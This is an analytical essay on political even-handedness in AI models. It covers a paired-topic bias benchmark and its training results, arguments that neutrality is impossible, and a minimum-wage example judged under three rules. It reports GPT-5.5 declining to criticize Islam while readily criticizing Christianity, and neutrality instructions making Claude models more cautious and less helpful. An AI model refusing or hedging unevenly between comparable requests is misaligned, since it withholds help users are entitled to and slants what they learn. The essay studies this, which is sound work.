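A model can help equally with two similar requests and still frame its answers differently. When Phan and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it listed institutional abuse, persecution and other harms at length. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to make "a blanket attack" on any religion and offered criticism of particular laws and movements. Each response might seem reasonable on its own, and the difference is visible only when someone compares the two.

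Their test uses 50 pairs of topics, such as socialism and capitalism or Obama and Reagan, and asks for both positive and negative accounts of each. A judging model gives every response two kinds of score:

- **Sentiment Consistency** compares the framing of the two responses in a pair. The judge looks for 38 techniques, such as adding caveats for one side only or choosing extreme examples to represent a whole group.
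- **Helpfulness Consistency** rates how directly each response does what the user asked.

The name of the second measure is misleading because the judge rates each response separately and the test averages the results. On an evenly spaced scale, a model that fully helped one side and refused the other would score 50 percent, the same as a model that half-helped both. The two models would probably score differently on the first measure.

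A model can score well on framing by hedging everything, or on helpfulness by enthusiastically arguing whatever the user wants. Phan and colleagues therefore trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, on both measures at once, with about 500 prompts for each. For framing, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each prompt, and the reward was highest when Qwen's answer fell midway between them. The training multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a balanced but empty answer received no reward.

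| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Even-handedness on Anthropic's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 21 percent | 52 percent | 82 percent |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 62 percent | 95 percent | 98 percent |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 percent | 73 percent | 91 percent |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 percent | 76 percent | 90 percent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33 percent | 79 percent | 82 percent |
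| Grok 4.3 | 25 percent | 72 percent | 53 percent |

Before its training, Qwen was even-handed on 82 percent of Anthropic's pairs but scored only 21 percent for framing. A developer who ran only Anthropic's test would have missed most of the framing problem.

Phan and colleagues also tried giving Claude models Anthropic's public instructions on even-handedness. Framing became more consistent, but helpfulness fell by about as much, so the average hardly changed. The instructions seem to have made the models more balanced by making them more cautious. Training improved both scores, so the trade-off between them isn't fixed, at least for a model that starts out as poorly as Qwen did.

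The training has a weakness that Wikipedia's rule avoids. If the evidence strongly supports one side, an answer midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one is a false balance. Phan and colleagues say their method targets only the contested gap between the two sides and leaves consensus positions alone, but neither reward directly measures whether a claim is true. They acknowledge that if the two model-written answers are lopsided, the trained model will have the same error. They add that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what people would agree on, and that developers might instead aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly.

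Their topics come from American and Western politics. Each test is a single question and answer, so a model that gradually adapts to a user's politics over a long conversation could pass.

### Is neutrality impossible?

Fisher and colleagues argue that no rule can make a model truly neutral. They say that even the idea of neutrality favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, over others, and that no one could verify that a developer had achieved it. A test of neutral consequences would require knowing what would have happened otherwise, and a test of neutral intentions would require reading the developer's mind. Their technical argument is that developers train models on human writing and human judgments, both of which carry political biases, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a slanted answer to a particular user.

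Fisher and colleagues take from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. Four of these apply to a single answer. The table shows which of five qualities they think each one sacrifices: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and the user's control over what they see.

| Technique | What the model does | What it sacrifices |
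|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Says something related without answering | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | Safety, fairness |

The last column records judgments rather than measurements. *Embracing Contradiction* says that refusal "achieved 100% safety scores" in one evaluation, but this seems to be a misreading. The experiment measured how often models used each technique, and 100 percent was the rate at which GPT-4o refused harmful questions.

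Fisher and colleagues wanted models to give several views on political opinion questions, and GPT-4o did so on 99 percent of them. They thought questions about rights in the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights deserved direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several views on 69 percent of these and avoided another 17 percent. Developers have since replaced both models. GPT-4o also classified the answers, and human checkers agreed with its classifications on only 75 percent of a small sample.

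Fisher and colleagues cite earlier research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias. This is some evidence that disclosing a bias with a label such as "this answer leans left", though worthwhile, doesn't stop the bias from influencing people. It is also a reason to doubt the part of the federal rule that permits partisan judgments as long as the user can readily see them.

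The other four techniques apply to a whole system or to the market. A model can answer every user alike, or reflect each user's own politics. A developer can publish a "political nutrition label" that describes a model's leanings, and a country can have many models with different slants. Reflecting each user's politics gives people what they want but hides the disagreement from them. A variety of models helps only those who consult more than one.

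### Equal treatment without equal effects

A developer can reply that a rule may require equal treatment without promising equal effects. Rawls rejected neutrality of effect because, as *Embracing Contradiction* explains, educational institutions inevitably sway the society around them. Raz made a similar point about staying neutral between the ideals people will adopt in future. A chatbot that answers millions of political questions will also change some minds. Phan and colleagues cite a study of 935 voters in which short conversations with models reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20 percent of Trump supporters.

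But a referee can apply the same rules to both teams even if one team wins. Likewise, a developer doesn't need to know how a model's answers will affect an election to check whether it gives opposing requests similar effort, applies the same standard of evidence and uses equally neutral words. Fisher and colleagues accept something close to this, allowing that neutrality of justification (not basing political principles on the superiority of one idea of the good life) may be possible for people who accept the values behind it.

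The reply is good, but it leaves open which requests a model should treat alike. Requests to argue for and against the Affordable Care Act are a natural pair. Requests to argue that vaccines cause autism and that they don't are also opposites, but equal effort on both would mislead people. Someone has to decide which questions count as contested, and people who disagree with that decision may call it partisan. So the rule needs a standard of evidence as well as one of balance, and the standard of evidence will sometimes favour one side.

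### One question under three rules

Suppose someone asks, "Should my state raise its minimum wage from $12 to $16 an hour?" In this invented case, 60 percent of reliable studies of such rises find small job losses, 30 percent find none and 10 percent find large ones. Among the state's residents, 65 percent support the rise.

| Rule | An answer that follows it |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia's due weight | "Most studies find that a rise like this costs a few jobs. A sizeable minority find no losses, and a few find large ones. Supporters say higher pay is worth that risk, and opponents disagree." |
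| The federal rule | "It would probably cost some jobs, but studies disagree about how many. Whether the higher pay is worth it is a political judgment." |
| Anthropic's equal treatment | "Supporters argue that it would raise pay for the lowest earners and reduce poverty. Opponents argue that it would cost some workers their jobs and raise prices." |

The user learns most about the research from the due weight answer, which orders findings by the share of studies behind each. The residents' 65 percent does not affect how much space each view gets, although the answer could report a poll as a fact. If reliable sources publish supporters' moral arguments more often than opponents', supporters will also get more space on the value question, where the number of articles is a much weaker reason for it.

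The federal answer is the shortest and states the uncertainty, but it leaves out the finding of no job losses and both sides' reasons. The rule is also unclear about whether the model may recommend the rise. A user who asks "should" has arguably prompted the model for a judgment. If so, the model could recommend the rise without breaking the ban on hidden judgments. Another agency might decide that a "nonpartisan" tool must not make such a recommendation.

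The equal treatment answer gives both sides the same space, which suits the dispute over values. But it leaves out that 90 percent of the studies found small losses or none. Anthropic also asks Claude to be accurate, so a better answer would add that finding. The finding might help supporters more than opponents, but including it would still be equal treatment as long as Claude would just as readily report one that helped opponents.

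The rules differ more when the evidence is stronger. If 97 percent of the studies found small losses, an answer under due weight would give the other findings only a clause or omit them. The federal rule would call for a more confident answer. Anthropic's paired test would hardly change, because a user could still ask for an essay for or against the rise and expect the same effort on either.

American voters often decide on minimum wages in state ballot measures. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) found that people were much more likely to ask for help choosing in judicial races and ballot measures than in high-profile contests. Such requests were rare overall. According to Anthropic, people asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of US conversations in a one-week sample from September and October 2026. An instruction not to volunteer political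 opinions doesn't settle what to do when a voter asks for one. A conditional answer would at least help the voter decide: "If higher pay for most low earners matters more to you than the risk that a few lose their jobs, vote yes. Otherwise, vote no."
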